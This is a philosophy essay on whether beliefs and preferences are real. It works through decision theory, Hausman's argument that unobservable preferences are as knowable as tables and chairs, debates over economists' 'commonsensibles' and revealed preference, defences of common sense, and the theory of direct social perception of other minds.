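# Are beliefs and preferences real? The commonsense case, its rivals, and what it licenses us to say about artificial agents

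## What beliefs and preferences are, and what it means to call them real

Beliefs and preferences are the states of mind people most often cite to explain what somebody did. To believe something is to take it to be true, and to prefer something is to rank it above an alternative. Nobody can see, hear or touch these states, and since at least the early twentieth century philosophers, psychologists and economists have argued over whether they exist, what they would be, and how anyone could tell whether a particular person has one.

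In everyday English, "I believe" often signals doubt or religious conviction, but philosophers use the word in a more mundane sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that people believe a vast number of things they are not thinking about, such as that they have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a stance towards a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses. If one person believes that it will rain, another hopes so and a third doubts it, all three have attitudes to the same proposition. Desires are propositional attitudes too. A preference adds a comparison. For example, someone who wants both tea and coffee may prefer tea, meaning they want it more.

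### Explaining what somebody did

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, ask why a man called Franz left his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He went because he wanted coffee and believed that there was coffee at Starbucks and none in the office.

In that answer, the desire supplies an end, and the belief ties it to a way of reaching it. The belief about Starbucks would not make Franz go anywhere without the desire. He presumably also believes that there is a post office down the road, and he doesn't go there. If he had only the desire, he would not know where to go, and if a colleague has just filled the coffee pot, the same desire will keep him at his desk. The answer also assumes other attitudes. Franz must believe that the shop is open, and he must not mind the walk so much that the coffee stops being worth it.

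Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people traditionally take a belief and a desire to be both the causes of an action and the agent's reasons for it, so explaining the action by them lets others see the sense in it. A shove would also explain why Franz left the room, but it would not give his reason for leaving. A belief can be part of his reason even when it is false. If Starbucks had run out of coffee that morning, Franz would still have gone there for the same reason.

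Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people in this way folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists other names for it, including commonsense psychology and belief-desire psychology. Courts, schools and clinics all rely on the practice. For example, whether someone who walked off with another person's coat is a thief depends on whether they believed the coat was their own. An attribution is the claim that a particular agent has a particular belief, desire or preference.

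### The same explanation in numbers

Decision theory is economists' and philosophers' formal version of Franz's story. It replaces his wants with a preference ordering, a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst. In the standard theory, the ordering must be complete, so that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so that anyone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water prefers coffee to water. A utility function then assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The theory replaces beliefs with subjective probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how confident the agent is that something is true.

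"Utility" once meant pleasure or happiness, and in Bentham and Mill it still does. Decision theorists today usually mean only a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as the weights:

EU(act) = P(state 1) × U(outcome in state 1) + P(state 2) × U(outcome in state 2) + …

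A state is anything outside the agent's control that affects how things turn out. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. This simple form of the rule requires that the act not change the probabilities of the states. It is safe to assume, for example, that carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain.

Suppose a woman going for a walk thinks the probability of rain is 0.3. Walking with an umbrella is worth 8 to her in any weather, because carrying it is a mild nuisance. Walking without one is worth 10 if she stays dry and 0 if she gets wet.

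| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

She should take the umbrella, because taking it scores 8 and leaving it scores 7. A change in either her belief about rain or her preferences can reverse the result. If she thinks the probability of rain is only 0.1, leaving the umbrella scores 9 and she should leave it; the two acts tie when the probability is 0.2. If she keeps the original probability of 0.3 but minds getting wet less, so that it is worth 5, leaving the umbrella scores 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5, and she should again leave it. A neighbour who saw only that she went out without it could not tell whether she thought rain was unlikely or didn't much mind getting wet. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer preferences from choices alone.

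The second change also shows that the calculation needs more than a ranking of outcomes. The walker's ranking is the same whether getting wet is worth 0 or 5 (dry without the umbrella, then dry with it, then wet), but the right act differs because it also depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility. The numbers themselves are partly arbitrary. If we double all the original utilities and add 3, the two acts score 19 and 17 instead of 8 and 7, and the same act still scores higher. Changing the scale and zero point doesn't affect which act is best, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect which of two days is warmer. So it would be a mistake to think of a utility of 10 as an amount of something in the walker's head.

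Most decision theorists take preference as the basic notion and derive utility from it. They rely on representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences, including preferences between gambles, meet certain conditions, then there are utilities that describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Some versions also derive the probabilities from the preferences.

The philosopher David Lewis thought this account was very close to what Franz's colleagues say about him, and called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Dietrich and List agree, as does Hausman (1998) in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, a philosopher's essay on what economists need to claim about the things in their theories. Hausman grants that nothing in ordinary life corresponds exactly to a complete preference ordering, and that people's confidence is seldom as precise or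 coherent as a probability. He regards the formal notions as idealised versions of familiar ones, which seems right for a case as simple as the umbrella.

Thoma objects to reading the formal preferences in a decision model as states of mind. Everyday explanations mention coarse objects of desire, such as drinking some coffee. But the outcomes in a decision model have to include everything the agent cares about, so the corresponding preference is for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for one's flatmate, and so on. She doubts that people have such finely specified attitudes, even when they act for good reasons. Her objection does not apply to Franz's plain desire for coffee. The well-known experiments in which people's choices depart from expected utility theory also count only against the idealisation, because a person can violate the theory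 and still want coffee.

### What a realist claims

A realist about something holds that it exists, or that claims about it are true. One can be a realist about numbers, moral values or electrons without being a realist about the other two. Most of the vocabulary in the debate about beliefs comes from the debate about electrons, because beliefs and electrons are both unobservable.

"Unobservable" has a narrow meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* calls things observable if people can perceive them with their unaided senses under favourable conditions, as they can planets and platypuses, and unobservable if they cannot, as with proteins and protons. Unobservable things can still be real and knowable. Dietrich and List give the example of a cloud chamber, in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail of water droplets, and few people doubt that the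 particle was there.

Hausman divides scientific realism into four claims:

1. **Goals.** Science aims to discover the truth about its subject as well as to help people act, and theories should serve both aims.
2. **Truth.** What theories say, including what they say about unobservables, is true or false, and it should be true.
3. **Existence.** The unobservable things to which true theories refer exist.
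4. **Knowledge.** People can have good reason or evidence for theories, including theories about unobservables.

The third claim is that if a theory is true, the things it refers to exist. This leaves open which theories are true, so someone could accept all four claims and still deny that beliefs exist, by holding that folk psychology is false.

Two well-known opponents of realism attack different items on this list. Instrumentalists dispute the goals. They hold that the ultimate aims of science are practical and that theories are tools for achieving them. Hausman's example is ancient astronomy. Aristotle's theory that solid crystalline spheres carried the planets made some physical sense but predicted their positions poorly. Ptolemy's circles upon circles gave much better predictions, good enough to improve the calendar, even though they made no physical sense. People impressed by that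 success could conclude that astronomy needed only to predict where the planets would appear. Some instrumentalists go further and say that claims about unobservables are neither true nor false. Others leave the matter open because they think it doesn't affect a theory's value as a tool. The economist Milton Friedman, who in 1953 made prediction the ultimate goal of a science, never asked whether economics refers to unobservables.

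An instrumentalist would keep saying that Franz wants coffee for as long as saying so helps predict where he will be at eleven o'clock.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objects to the fourth claim, at least as Hausman reads him. Van Fraassen agrees that science aims at truth and not only at usefulness, but he limits that aim to truth about observable things. He calls a theory "empirically adequate" if everything it says about observable things is true, even if what it says about unobservable things is false. His view, constructive empiricism, takes talk of electrons literally and allows that electrons may exist, but holds that a scientist who accepts a theory about them need only believe that it is empirically adequate. According to Hausman, van Fraassen holds this view because he thinks people cannot get evidence about unobservable things.

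That account makes van Fraassen's view sound stricter than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* stresses that his doctrine concerns the aim of science, not what individuals should believe. A constructive empiricist can believe in electrons, though that belief goes beyond what the aim of science requires. The stronger view, that no evidence could bear on unobservables, is more worrying here because it would mean nobody could know what Franz wanted. Hausman is arguing against this stronger view when he says that beliefs and preferences, which people already take for granted in everyday life, are no more problematic than observable things. His argument does little against instrumentalists, who disagree about what theories are for.

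### Four questions to keep apart

"Are beliefs and preferences real?" can mean several things, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

In the plainest sense, calling beliefs and preferences real means that they exist. People once explained events by witches, and early chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but neither exists. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that beliefs will also turn out not to exist.

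If beliefs and preferences exist, we still have to say what they are. One answer is that a belief is a disposition, a tendency to act, react or feel in certain ways under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. A broader family of answers, called functionalism, is that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, other mental states and behaviour. The belief that it is raining would be the state that typically results from seeing or hearing rain, combines with other beliefs in reasoning, and leads a person who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. People disagree about preferences in the same way. In later work, Hausman came to define a preference as an overall judgement that one option is better than another, while many economists use the word only for what a person chooses or would choose.

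Much of the disagreement is about how much folk psychology commits its users to. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "heavy-duty" reading, saying that Franz wanted coffee means that something inside him, with that content, caused him to walk to Starbucks. On a "light-duty" reading, the remark doesn't commit the speaker to any such inner cause, so nothing neuroscientists find in Franz's brain has to count against it.

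Whether anyone can know that a particular attribution is true is a separate question. When a dinner guest praises the soup, there may be a definite fact about whether she liked it, even if her host has no way to find out. Such doubts are ordinary and concern particular cases, so they don't support the idea that people have no preferences.

The last question is which kinds of agent can have beliefs and preferences, and the answer depends heavily on what one takes beliefs to be. Some philosophers have thought that belief requires language, which would exclude infants and animals. Economists apply decision theory to firms, and experimenters have applied it with some success to rats and pigeons. But even if a utility function fits a pigeon's choices well, that alone does not show that the pigeon prefers anything in the way Franz does. Thermostats and chess computers used to count as believers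 only on theories that required little more than the right dispositions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that large language models, AI systems trained to continue text, might qualify under a wider range of theories than anyone had expected of a machine, if their inner representations are complex enough.

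## The argument that unobservable beliefs are as secure as tables and chairs

One reason to doubt that Franz wants coffee, or that anyone wants anything, is that nobody can perceive a want. Hausman asks, "Who has ever seen or smelt a preference?", but he thinks the doubt is mostly misplaced. He was writing for economists, some of whom had taken it seriously. In 1960 the economist Fritz Machlup compared "money illusion", people's tendency to think about sums of money without allowing for changes in what they will buy, to the neutrino, a particle physicists had introduced to make sense of their measurements. Machlup wrote that nobody could claim direct experience of illusions in other people's minds. He thought economists could test such ideas only through their consequences for things like prices, and he sometimes concluded that it was a mistake to ask whether the ideas themselves were true.

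Hausman replies that economists' claims about minds usually seem to be false rather than untestable, as Machlup feared. One example is the claim that "people's preferences are always transitive". To show that it is false, someone must find people who prefer coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee, and this requires evidence about what they prefer.

### What "observable" means

In what Hausman calls the "absolute" sense, a thing is observable only if sensory experience alone can establish that it is there. Beliefs and preferences are not observable in this sense, but neither are tables and chairs. A good enough virtual-reality device could give someone every experience of sitting at a kitchen table with no table in the room. Hausman thinks that perceiving a table involves at least an implicit inference from effects on the senses to their material cause, though nobody consciously reasons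 from patches of colour to a table. People who insist that knowledge must rest on something more direct risk ending up with phenomenalism, the view that talk about physical objects is really talk about experiences. At best, they must conclude that nothing in any science is observable. Neither result is a reason to doubt beliefs in particular.

Van Fraassen, who limits the aim of science to truth about observable things, uses a more modest standard: what the unaided human senses can detect, as determined by the science of perception. Hausman calls this drawing the line "naturalistically". Tables and minnows are observable in this sense, but amoebae are not, because people need a lens to see them, though they would be if human sight were sharper. Mass is a more extreme case, because it is hard to imagine any change in our senses that would let us see it, although anyone with scales can measure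 it by its effects. Hausman puts beliefs and preferences on the unobservable side, with mass and amoebae.

He also doubts that this line matters as much as van Fraassen needs it to. He asks why the strength of the lenses in our eyes should decide whether we can have evidence about minnows or amoebae. Most of what any scientist knows comes from other people's reports. If a colleague's report of what she saw can justify a conclusion, van Fraassen has to explain why a reading from a reliable and well-understood instrument can't. But Hausman doesn't rest his case on this objection, because it would apply equally to every science and he thinks economics differs from physics.

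### The argument step by step

His argument runs as follows.

1. In the absolute sense, beliefs and preferences are unobservable, but so are tables and chairs. This sense gives no reason to trust claims about tables more than claims about beliefs.
2. In the naturalistic sense, tables are observable, while beliefs and preferences are not.
3. Anti-realists about science accept the claims of everyday life. They doubt that anyone can know about the unobservable things that scientists add to it.
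4. Physicists have added such things, including electrons. Economists for the most part have not. The beliefs and preferences they write about have belonged to the everyday view of the world for millennia.
5. So anyone who doubts economists' claims about beliefs and preferences because these states are unobservable must doubt everyday claims about them too.
6. So anyone who accepts the everyday view must regard economists' claims about beliefs and preferences as "no more problematic than are claims concerning observables".

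To illustrate the fifth step, Hausman imagines a woman who is an anti-realist about economics. To be consistent, she has to say she can't tell whether her son prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, or whether her aunt thinks aeroplanes can fly. Someone who doubts electrons can still believe everything about her family that other people believe about theirs, but someone who doubts preferences because they are unobservable can't.

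The conclusion holds only for people who accept the everyday view. Hausman says that philosophers can challenge that view and that some expect us to stop mentioning beliefs one day. He calls the long history of talk about beliefs "a dubious epistemological credential". People believed in witches for a long time too. The history matters to him only because it shows that someone who accepts ordinary life has already accepted beliefs. He declines to call this an argument for realism in economics, because that would suggest that realists and anti-realists could agree about everyday life and then disagree about what economists say, which he thinks they can't. He never says that beliefs are observable, and in a footnote he uses this point to distinguish his argument from one that the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg published in 1976.

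The sixth step is the least secure. According to the fifth, if you accept the everyday claims, you can't consistently reject the economists' claims just because they concern something unobservable. It doesn't follow that the claims are equally certain. A mother can know that her son prefers chocolate and still be surer that there is a table in front of her. Common sense allows for this difference, since people often say that you never really know what somebody is thinking but don't express the same doubt about chairs.

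Hausman seems to mean something narrower. He says that claims about preferences and probabilities are problematic because of "their specific empirical difficulties", not because they introduce a new kind of unobservable thing. For example, a dinner guest who praises the soup may only be being polite, so her praise is weak evidence that she likes it. Her liking for soup is also unobservable, but that adds no further difficulty. On this reading the sixth step does follow, but it leaves plenty of room to doubt particular attributions.

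### What would count as a new unobservable

The fourth step depends on a distinction between new unobservables and familiar ones. Hausman thinks that Karl Marx introduced a new one, the "labour value" of a commodity, meaning the amount of socially necessary labour that goes into producing it. If workers made something with no tools or other capital, one might be able to observe how long it took and defend an estimate of how much of that time was necessary. In general, though, nobody can observe this quantity or measure it in a way that isn't arbitrary.

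The rate of unemployment is different because it is an average. Nobody can see the average height of the students in a lecture hall, but anyone can work it out by measuring them. Inflation is harder to measure because people buy different things and those things change, so any measure of it is partly arbitrary. Hausman sees little connection between that difficulty and the old worries about quarks. He allows that a few modern notions, such as "human capital", may count as new unobservables, but thinks they are relatively unimportant in economics.

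The firm is a harder case. Until recently, the firm in economic theory had no internal organisation that mattered. Its only aim was to maximise its net returns, and it knew exactly how much it could produce from any combination of inputs. This could be read as a simplified description of McDonald's, or as an accurate description of something else that economists also call a firm. Hausman favours the first reading because of how economists responded to criticism. Critics complained that real firms are not like that, and economists came to use a theory that allows for conflicts of interest inside firms and for the costs of making deals. Neither the complaint nor the change would make sense unless the original theory was about real firms.

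The same test works for preferences. Real people's preferences are sometimes intransitive. Economists have treated this as a problem for their theory, which means they intended it to describe real people's preferences. They have also replied that the theory was never about what goes on in anyone's mind, in which case they must have meant something else.

### Whether utilities and probabilities are ordinary beliefs and desires

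The philosopher Richard Bradley objected to Hausman that someone could accept that people act on their beliefs and desires, but deny that anyone has subjective probabilities or a complete preference ordering. These formal notions resemble the everyday ones but may not be the same. If they are different, accepting the everyday ones does not justify accepting the formal ones.

Hausman still treats the formal notions as idealised versions of belief and desire, for three reasons. One is that people use the formal notions to explain and predict actions in the same way as they do belief and desire. In the umbrella example, the probability of rain plays the role of the walker's belief, and the utilities play the role of her desires.

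Another reason is that experimenters rely on everyday attributions when they measure the formal quantities. Suppose a man likes coffee best, then tea, then water. An experimenter sets the utility of coffee at 1 and the utility of water at 0, and wants to find the utility of tea. She offers him either tea for certain or a coin toss that gets him coffee on heads and water on tails. If he doesn't mind which he gets, she calculates:

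U(tea) = P(heads) × 1 + P(tails) × 0 = 0.5

She gets 0.5 only because she assumes he believes the coin is fair. If he thinks the probability of heads is 0.7, the same indifference means tea is worth 0.7 to him. So she cannot measure his utilities without attributing an ordinary belief to him.

Hausman's remaining reason is that the theory's axioms are plausible only because we associate preferences with desires. Most people find it natural that preferences should be transitive, but they would not expect this of a relation they knew nothing about. Some relations are not transitive. In football, for example, one team can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

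The point about measurement is the most persuasive, because it concerns what experimenters have to assume to get any numbers at all. The point about explanation is weaker, because two different things can do the same job. It settles the matter only for functionalists, who hold that anything that does the job of a belief is a belief. According to Thoma, though, most philosophical decision theorists agree with Hausman that decision theorists should give folk-psychological explanations. It also helps Hausman's case that scientists routinely idealise familiar things. An astronomer who treats Mars as a point is still describing Mars, though inaccurately, and an economist who gives Franz a complete ranking of all possible drinks may likewise be describing Franz's ordinary preferences inaccurately.

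### Mäki's commonsensibles

The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki reached a similar position. In *Realistic realism about unrealistic models*, he recalls that Rosenberg's suggestions about folk psychology inspired him to generalise. He came to think that economists deal with everyday items such as preferences, households and prices, which they modify and rearrange, and he called these items "commonsensibles". In *Are preferences for real?*, the philosopher Guala gives tables, chairs, flowers and birds as further examples. He says that most philosophers are realists about commonsensibles and build the rest of our knowledge of the world on them, although our intuitions about them can still be wrong.

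Lehtinen explains in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics* that Mäki considers preferences and beliefs "observables of sorts" because they belong to everyday experience. Hausman's wording is better, because if we call a preference observable, even of a sort, we have to say how anyone observes one. Mäki doesn't need to call preferences observable to argue that we know about commonsensibles independently of what economists say about them. For example, Friedman could call the standard theory of the firm unrealistic only because he already knew something about firms.

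Mäki infers that realists about economics have little reason to argue about whether preferences exist, and should instead ask whether preferences cause what economists say they cause. He also infers that constructive empiricism, with its special caution about unobservables, has little bearing on economics. Lehtinen is less sure, because a theory about preferences can be false even if we know that preferences exist, especially when the theory simplifies and idealises them. Someone who doubts that such theories are true can therefore go on doubting. This seems right. The mother knows that her son prefers chocolate, but she can't vouch for a different sort of claim, such as an economist's prediction that families like hers will buy a fifth less chocolate ice cream if its price rises by a tenth.

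### When economists mean something else by "preference"

Mäki and Hausman both assume that economists who write "preference" mean roughly what other people mean. Hands (2012), in *Realism, commonsensibles, and economics*, objects that some do not. He points to contemporary revealed preference theory, a branch of economics in which "she prefers coffee to tea" describes the pattern of a shopper's choices and implies nothing about what she feels or thinks. Lehtinen summarises Hands as arguing that "preference", "utility" and, to some extent, "choice" have radically different meanings in this theory from their everyday ones. Hands opens his chapter by quoting the economist John Neville Keynes, who warned in 1890 that economists who borrow everyday words should keep fairly close to their customary sense.

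If Hands is right, Mäki can't say that economists deal only with commonsensibles. But Hausman's fourth step was that economists rarely introduce new unobservables, and a shopkeeper could observe and record a pattern in someone's purchases. So even if Hands is right, economists have given an old word a new meaning without introducing a new unobservable like the neutrino. Hausman can no longer be sure that an economist and a parent mean the same thing by "prefers", but this doesn't change what the parent knows about her son.

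According to Lehtinen, Hands ends up counting the mismatch against revealed preference theory, not as a reason to abandon Mäki's realism. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls that theory "completely untenable", though he acknowledges that Guala and others have challenged him. Guala thinks commonsensible realism is unstable and tends to collapse into behaviourism, the view that talk of preferences only redescribes choices.

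Philosophers can investigate, in part by asking people, whether economists use everyday words in their everyday sense. Nagatsu (2013), in *Experimental Philosophy of Economics*, proposed using experiments and surveys to inform the debate about commonsensibles, and illustrated ways to test different concepts of preference. The experiment he later published with Kaire Põder was about the concept of choice.

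Nagatsu and Põder (2019), in *What is the economic concept of choice?*, test a conjecture by the philosopher Don Ross. In psychology and everyday life, a choice is a particular person settling on one option. Ross thinks economists instead mean a pattern in how a whole population's behaviour changes when incentives change. For example, if a city taxes sugary drinks and sales fall by a tenth, an economist can study the change in choice without knowing whether any particular shopper thought about it. Some behavioural economists argue that economic models of choice will improve as they become more psychologically realistic. If Ross is right, their argument fails because the models don't describe choice in the psychologist's sense.

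Nagatsu and Põder derived two predictions from the conjecture and tested them with a survey experiment. Their statistical analysis confirmed both, with some qualifications. They distinguished a strong version of commonsensible realism from a weak one. They proposed the weak version as a plausible explanation of their results, rather than concluding that economists have abandoned common sense altogether.

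This gives some support to Hands's general suspicion about economists' vocabulary, but little to his specific charge about preferences. We can watch somebody pick up a carton of milk but not watch her prefer it, so a result about "choice" may not carry over to "preference". A survey of how people use a word is also not evidence about whether the thing it names exists, since two people who disagree completely about what economists mean by "choice" can still agree that the boy prefers chocolate.

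### How much the argument implies about what beliefs are

Even if Hausman is right that the mother knows what her son prefers, she may have no idea what a preference is. People knew there was water long before chemists found out that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. In 1928 the physicist Arthur Eddington described writing at two tables, the solid, coloured one of everyday life and the scientific one, which is mostly empty space with electric charges rushing about. He thought only the scientific table was really there. It is more natural to conclude that there was one table and physicists had found out surprising things about it. Scientists may find out equally surprising things about preferences.

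On the "heavy-duty" reading of folk psychology, everyday attributions of beliefs and preferences are claims about inner causes. A mother at an ice-cream counter would then know something about how her son's mind is organised inside, although nobody has looked, and that is hard to believe. On the "light-duty" reading, the attributions imply nothing about inner causes. She can easily know that they are true, but her knowledge won't help anyone choose between theories of what beliefs and preferences are. Common sense is therefore weaker evidence that people have beliefs when the word "belief" is taken to imply more.

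Common sense rules out some theories. A philosopher might propose that only agents whose beliefs are perfectly consistent have any beliefs at all. Anyone who accepts the everyday view has to reject this proposal, however elegant it is, because nobody meets that standard and nearly every attribution of belief would therefore be false.

The limits of the argument also affect Hausman's own theory of preference. Hausman holds that preferences in economics are, and ought to be, "total subjective comparative evaluations". An evaluation is total if it takes account of everything that matters to the person in comparing the options. Everyday preferences are often less than total. The boy may prefer chocolate to vanilla in the everyday sense but ask for vanilla because he is on his way to a party in a white shirt, and on this occasion vanilla is what he prefers in Hausman's sense. Knowing his tastes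 therefore doesn't yet give his mother knowledge of a total evaluation, and Hausman needs other reasons to think that people have such evaluations, for example that they help explain what the boy ordered.

### Whether common sense deserves this much trust

Someone who doubts common sense will want to know why it should be the starting point. Common sense has a poor record on some subjects. For example, most people once found it obvious that the earth stands still.

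Philosophers who defend common sense usually defend only a small core of convictions that people rely on all the time, even if they deny them in philosophical discussion. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Thomas Reid listed several of these as first principles, which people accept without proof. He included the principles that the things we distinctly perceive by our senses really exist, that the people we talk to have life and intelligence, and that facial expressions, tones of voice and gestures indicate thoughts and dispositions of mind. G. E. Moore drew up a similar list in *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925). He claimed to know that he had a body, that the earth had existed for many years before he was born, and that he had had many beliefs, some true and some false. He also claimed to know that very many other people knew the same sort of thing about themselves. Both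 lists include minds as well as physical objects, as Hausman's argument requires.

Moore answered sceptics by comparing how certain their premises are with how certain the things they deny are. A sceptic might argue that nobody knows something unless she can rule out every way of being wrong about it. On this view, the mother doesn't know that her son prefers chocolate, because she can't rule out that he has been pretending to like it for years to please her. A reply in Moore's style is that it is more certain that she knows what her son likes than that knowledge requires ruling out every possible mistake, so we should reject the requirement. Reid replied differently to sceptics who distrust perception but trust their own reasoning. He asked why they should favour one of these faculties when both have the same origin.

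Critics rightly complain that Moore assumes exactly what the sceptic denies, and he is unlikely to convert any sceptics. But anyone who faces an argument with plausible premises and an incredible conclusion has to give up either a premise or the belief that the conclusion contradicts, and it is reasonable to give up whichever seems less certain. A more serious worry is that we may be unable to doubt something false, and neither Reid nor Moore proves that this doesn't happen.

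Their replies also work better against some opponents than others. The sceptic about other minds offers no replacement for what she rejects. The astronomers who said that the earth moves gave a better account of what everyone could see in the sky, so people were right to give up what had seemed obvious. Eliminativists, who deny that beliefs exist, hope to use neuroscience to give a better account too. The mother's certainty is still some evidence against them, but its weight depends on how good their replacement is.

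### Whether we know about preferences in the way we know about tables

Another difference between tables and preferences is that we understand how tables affect our senses. Light bounces off the table into the eye, the lens focuses it on the retina, and nerves carry signals to the brain. This understanding helps us know when not to trust our eyes. Anyone who understands how water bends light won't be fooled when a straight stick looks bent half under water.

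Nobody understands in comparable detail how a preference for chocolate affects what a boy does. It affects his behaviour only in combination with his other attitudes. He reaches for the brown tub because he thinks it is chocolate, and he might take vanilla if his grandmother had made it. People have rules of thumb about when to be suspicious, such as that guests flatter their hosts, but they learned these from experience rather than from a theory of how liking soup leads someone to say so.

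However, people don't need to understand optics to know about tables. Euclid and Ptolemy wrongly thought that we see by means of rays that travel out from the eye, but their eyes were still reliable. Similarly, the mother may be a reliable judge of her son's tastes even if she misunderstands how she judges them. She has heard what he says, seen what he picks, and noticed how he reacts when the shop has run out of chocolate, and these signs usually agree.

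Mass, which Hausman mentions only in passing, is a closer comparison than a table, because nobody can see it and we know about it by its effects. But anyone who suspects that a set of scales is faulty can test it with a standard weight. If the boy always says he prefers chocolate and always picks vanilla, his mother has no standard preference to check his words or his choices against. She has to work out which is misleading from what else she believes about him, for instance that he wants to agree with his older brother, and that attribution could be wrong too.

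So her reliability depends on having known him for years and on his being a human much like her. She would be less reliable about a stranger, and even less reliable about a newborn baby or an octopus. It is an open question whether the signs she has learned to read mean the same thing in an artificial agent.

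## The view that we perceive other minds directly, and its limits

Hausman grants that nobody can see what another person prefers. If he is wrong, most of his argument is unnecessary, because the mother could know by looking that her son wants chocolate ice cream, just as she knows there is a table in front of her. Defenders of direct social perception think that people do see some of one another's mental states. In *Direct Social Perception*, the philosopher Krueger gives the examples of seeing his partner's sadness in her slumped shoulders, his niece's joy in her laughter, and a friend's desire for a beer as he opens the refrigerator and reaches for a bottle.

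Psychologists have mostly assumed that we can't perceive other minds directly. Alan Leslie wrote in 1987 that other people's mental states are "completely hidden from the senses", so we can only infer them. Psychologists then disagreed about how we do this. According to theory-theory, people apply a largely unspoken theory of how minds work, much as a mechanic uses an engine's noise to work out what is wrong with it. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's place. In *Direct perception in the intersubjective context* (2008), the philosopher Gallagher opposed both theories because both hold that perception alone can't tell us what someone feels or intends.

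### The case for seeing anger in a face

People who watch a man redden, shout and slam a door seem to see that he is angry, rather than infer it from his movements. The German philosopher Max Scheler wrote in the early twentieth century that we take ourselves to be directly acquainted with a person's joy in his laughter and his shame in his blushing. Ludwig Wittgenstein added that people can describe a face as sad or bored when they can't describe its features in any other way. If they had inferred the sadness from the eyebrows and mouth, we might expect them to be able to say what those features were doing. This isn't conclusive, because people often use information they can't report, as when they recognise a friend's voice on the telephone but can't say what is distinctive about it.

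An obvious objection is that the man feels his anger while everyone else only sees him shout. Krueger and the Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi accept this difference but deny that it makes the onlookers' knowledge less direct. Seeing anger falls short as a way of knowing about it only if we make introspection the standard for everyone, and Krueger sees no reason to do that. Zahavi adds that there is arguably no more direct way to know that someone else is in pain than to see him writhe. That may be true, but the most direct way available need not be direct. A historian may have no more direct way to know what Caesar did than to read documents, but she doesn't perceive Caesar by reading them.

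People can also pretend to be in pain. An actor writhing on a stage may look exactly like a man in pain, and a sceptic will conclude that an onlooker sees only the writhing common to both cases, even when the pain is real. John McDowell rejects this inference in *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982), a paper that many defenders of direct perception draw on. He argues that the onlooker is aware of a mere appearance of pain when the man is acting, but of the fact that he is in pain when the pain is real, even if she couldn't have told the two cases apart. Similarly, the fact that a wax apple can fool people doesn't mean that those who look at real apples see only a shape and colour that wax could share.

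McDowell's argument removes an objection to direct perception, but it doesn't establish that pain or anger, like an apple, is the kind of thing people can see.

### What "direct" means

Much of the disagreement is about what "direct" means. In the weakest sense, perception is direct if the perceiver makes no conscious inference. Almost everyone agrees that people often recognise anger directly in this sense. A stronger claim is that the perceptual system makes no unconscious inferences either. A third claim is that people see the anger itself and not just signs of it. Someone could accept the first claim and deny the third. Similarly, fluent listeners understand a sentence without consciously working out what it means, but they hear the words and not the speaker's reasons for choosing them.

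Whether the perceptual system makes inferences depends on what counts as an inference, and the philosopher Spaulding complains in *On Direct Social Perception* that hardly anyone in the debate defines the term. She lists five meanings, from any computation in the brain to conscious deliberation with explicit premises and conclusions. Critics of direct perception usually use one of the looser meanings, and defenders one of the stricter ones. Even seeing a coffee cup takes inference in the loosest sense, because the visual system has to construct a solid object from edges and surfaces (Hausman says much the same about tables). But if inference means conscious deliberation, people almost never infer that somebody is angry.

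An argument about infants shows how this leads to stalemate. Albert Newen and two colleagues hold that we recognise emotions the way we recognise objects, by their patterns of features, and that inference would be too demanding for infants. Spaulding replies that a newborn who cries because another is crying has caught the other's distress and need not have recognised it. Older children do recognise emotions, but if inference includes learned associations that follow statistical rules, there is no reason to think small children can't do it.

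Fred Dretske's *Seeing and Knowing* (1969) draws a more useful distinction, between seeing a thing and seeing that something is so. An insect can see a tennis ball, in that it can tell the ball apart from its surroundings, but it can't see that the thing is a tennis ball, because it has no concept of one. Likewise, seeing Joe's anger differs from seeing that Joe is angry. Spaulding thinks defenders of direct perception need to claim that we see that Joe is angry. Seeing his anger without recognizing it as anger would not help anyone understand him.

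Dretske also pointed out that people can see that something is so by looking at something else. A driver can see that the tank is nearly empty by looking at the fuel gauge, without seeing the tank. So "I can see that he's angry" may be true even if anger is invisible. Likewise, the fact that people say "I can see that you think I'm wrong" doesn't settle whether thoughts are visible.

### How a feeling could be visible

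Anyone who claims that we see anger itself has to explain how anger could be visible. Krueger's answer is that an emotion consists partly of what happens in the brain and how the emotion feels, and partly of the scowl or the clenched fist. On this view, anyone who sees the scowl sees part of the anger.

Krueger's evidence comes from people with a limited ability to express emotion. People with Moebius syndrome are born with paralysed faces, and one man with the condition reported that he would "think happy or think sad" without really feeling it. Another man, whose face was temporarily paralysed by Bell's palsy, described an "emotional limbo" that lifted over several months as movement returned. People with severe spinal cord injuries have reported less intense fear and anger. Krueger concludes that part of an emotion is missing when a person can't express it.

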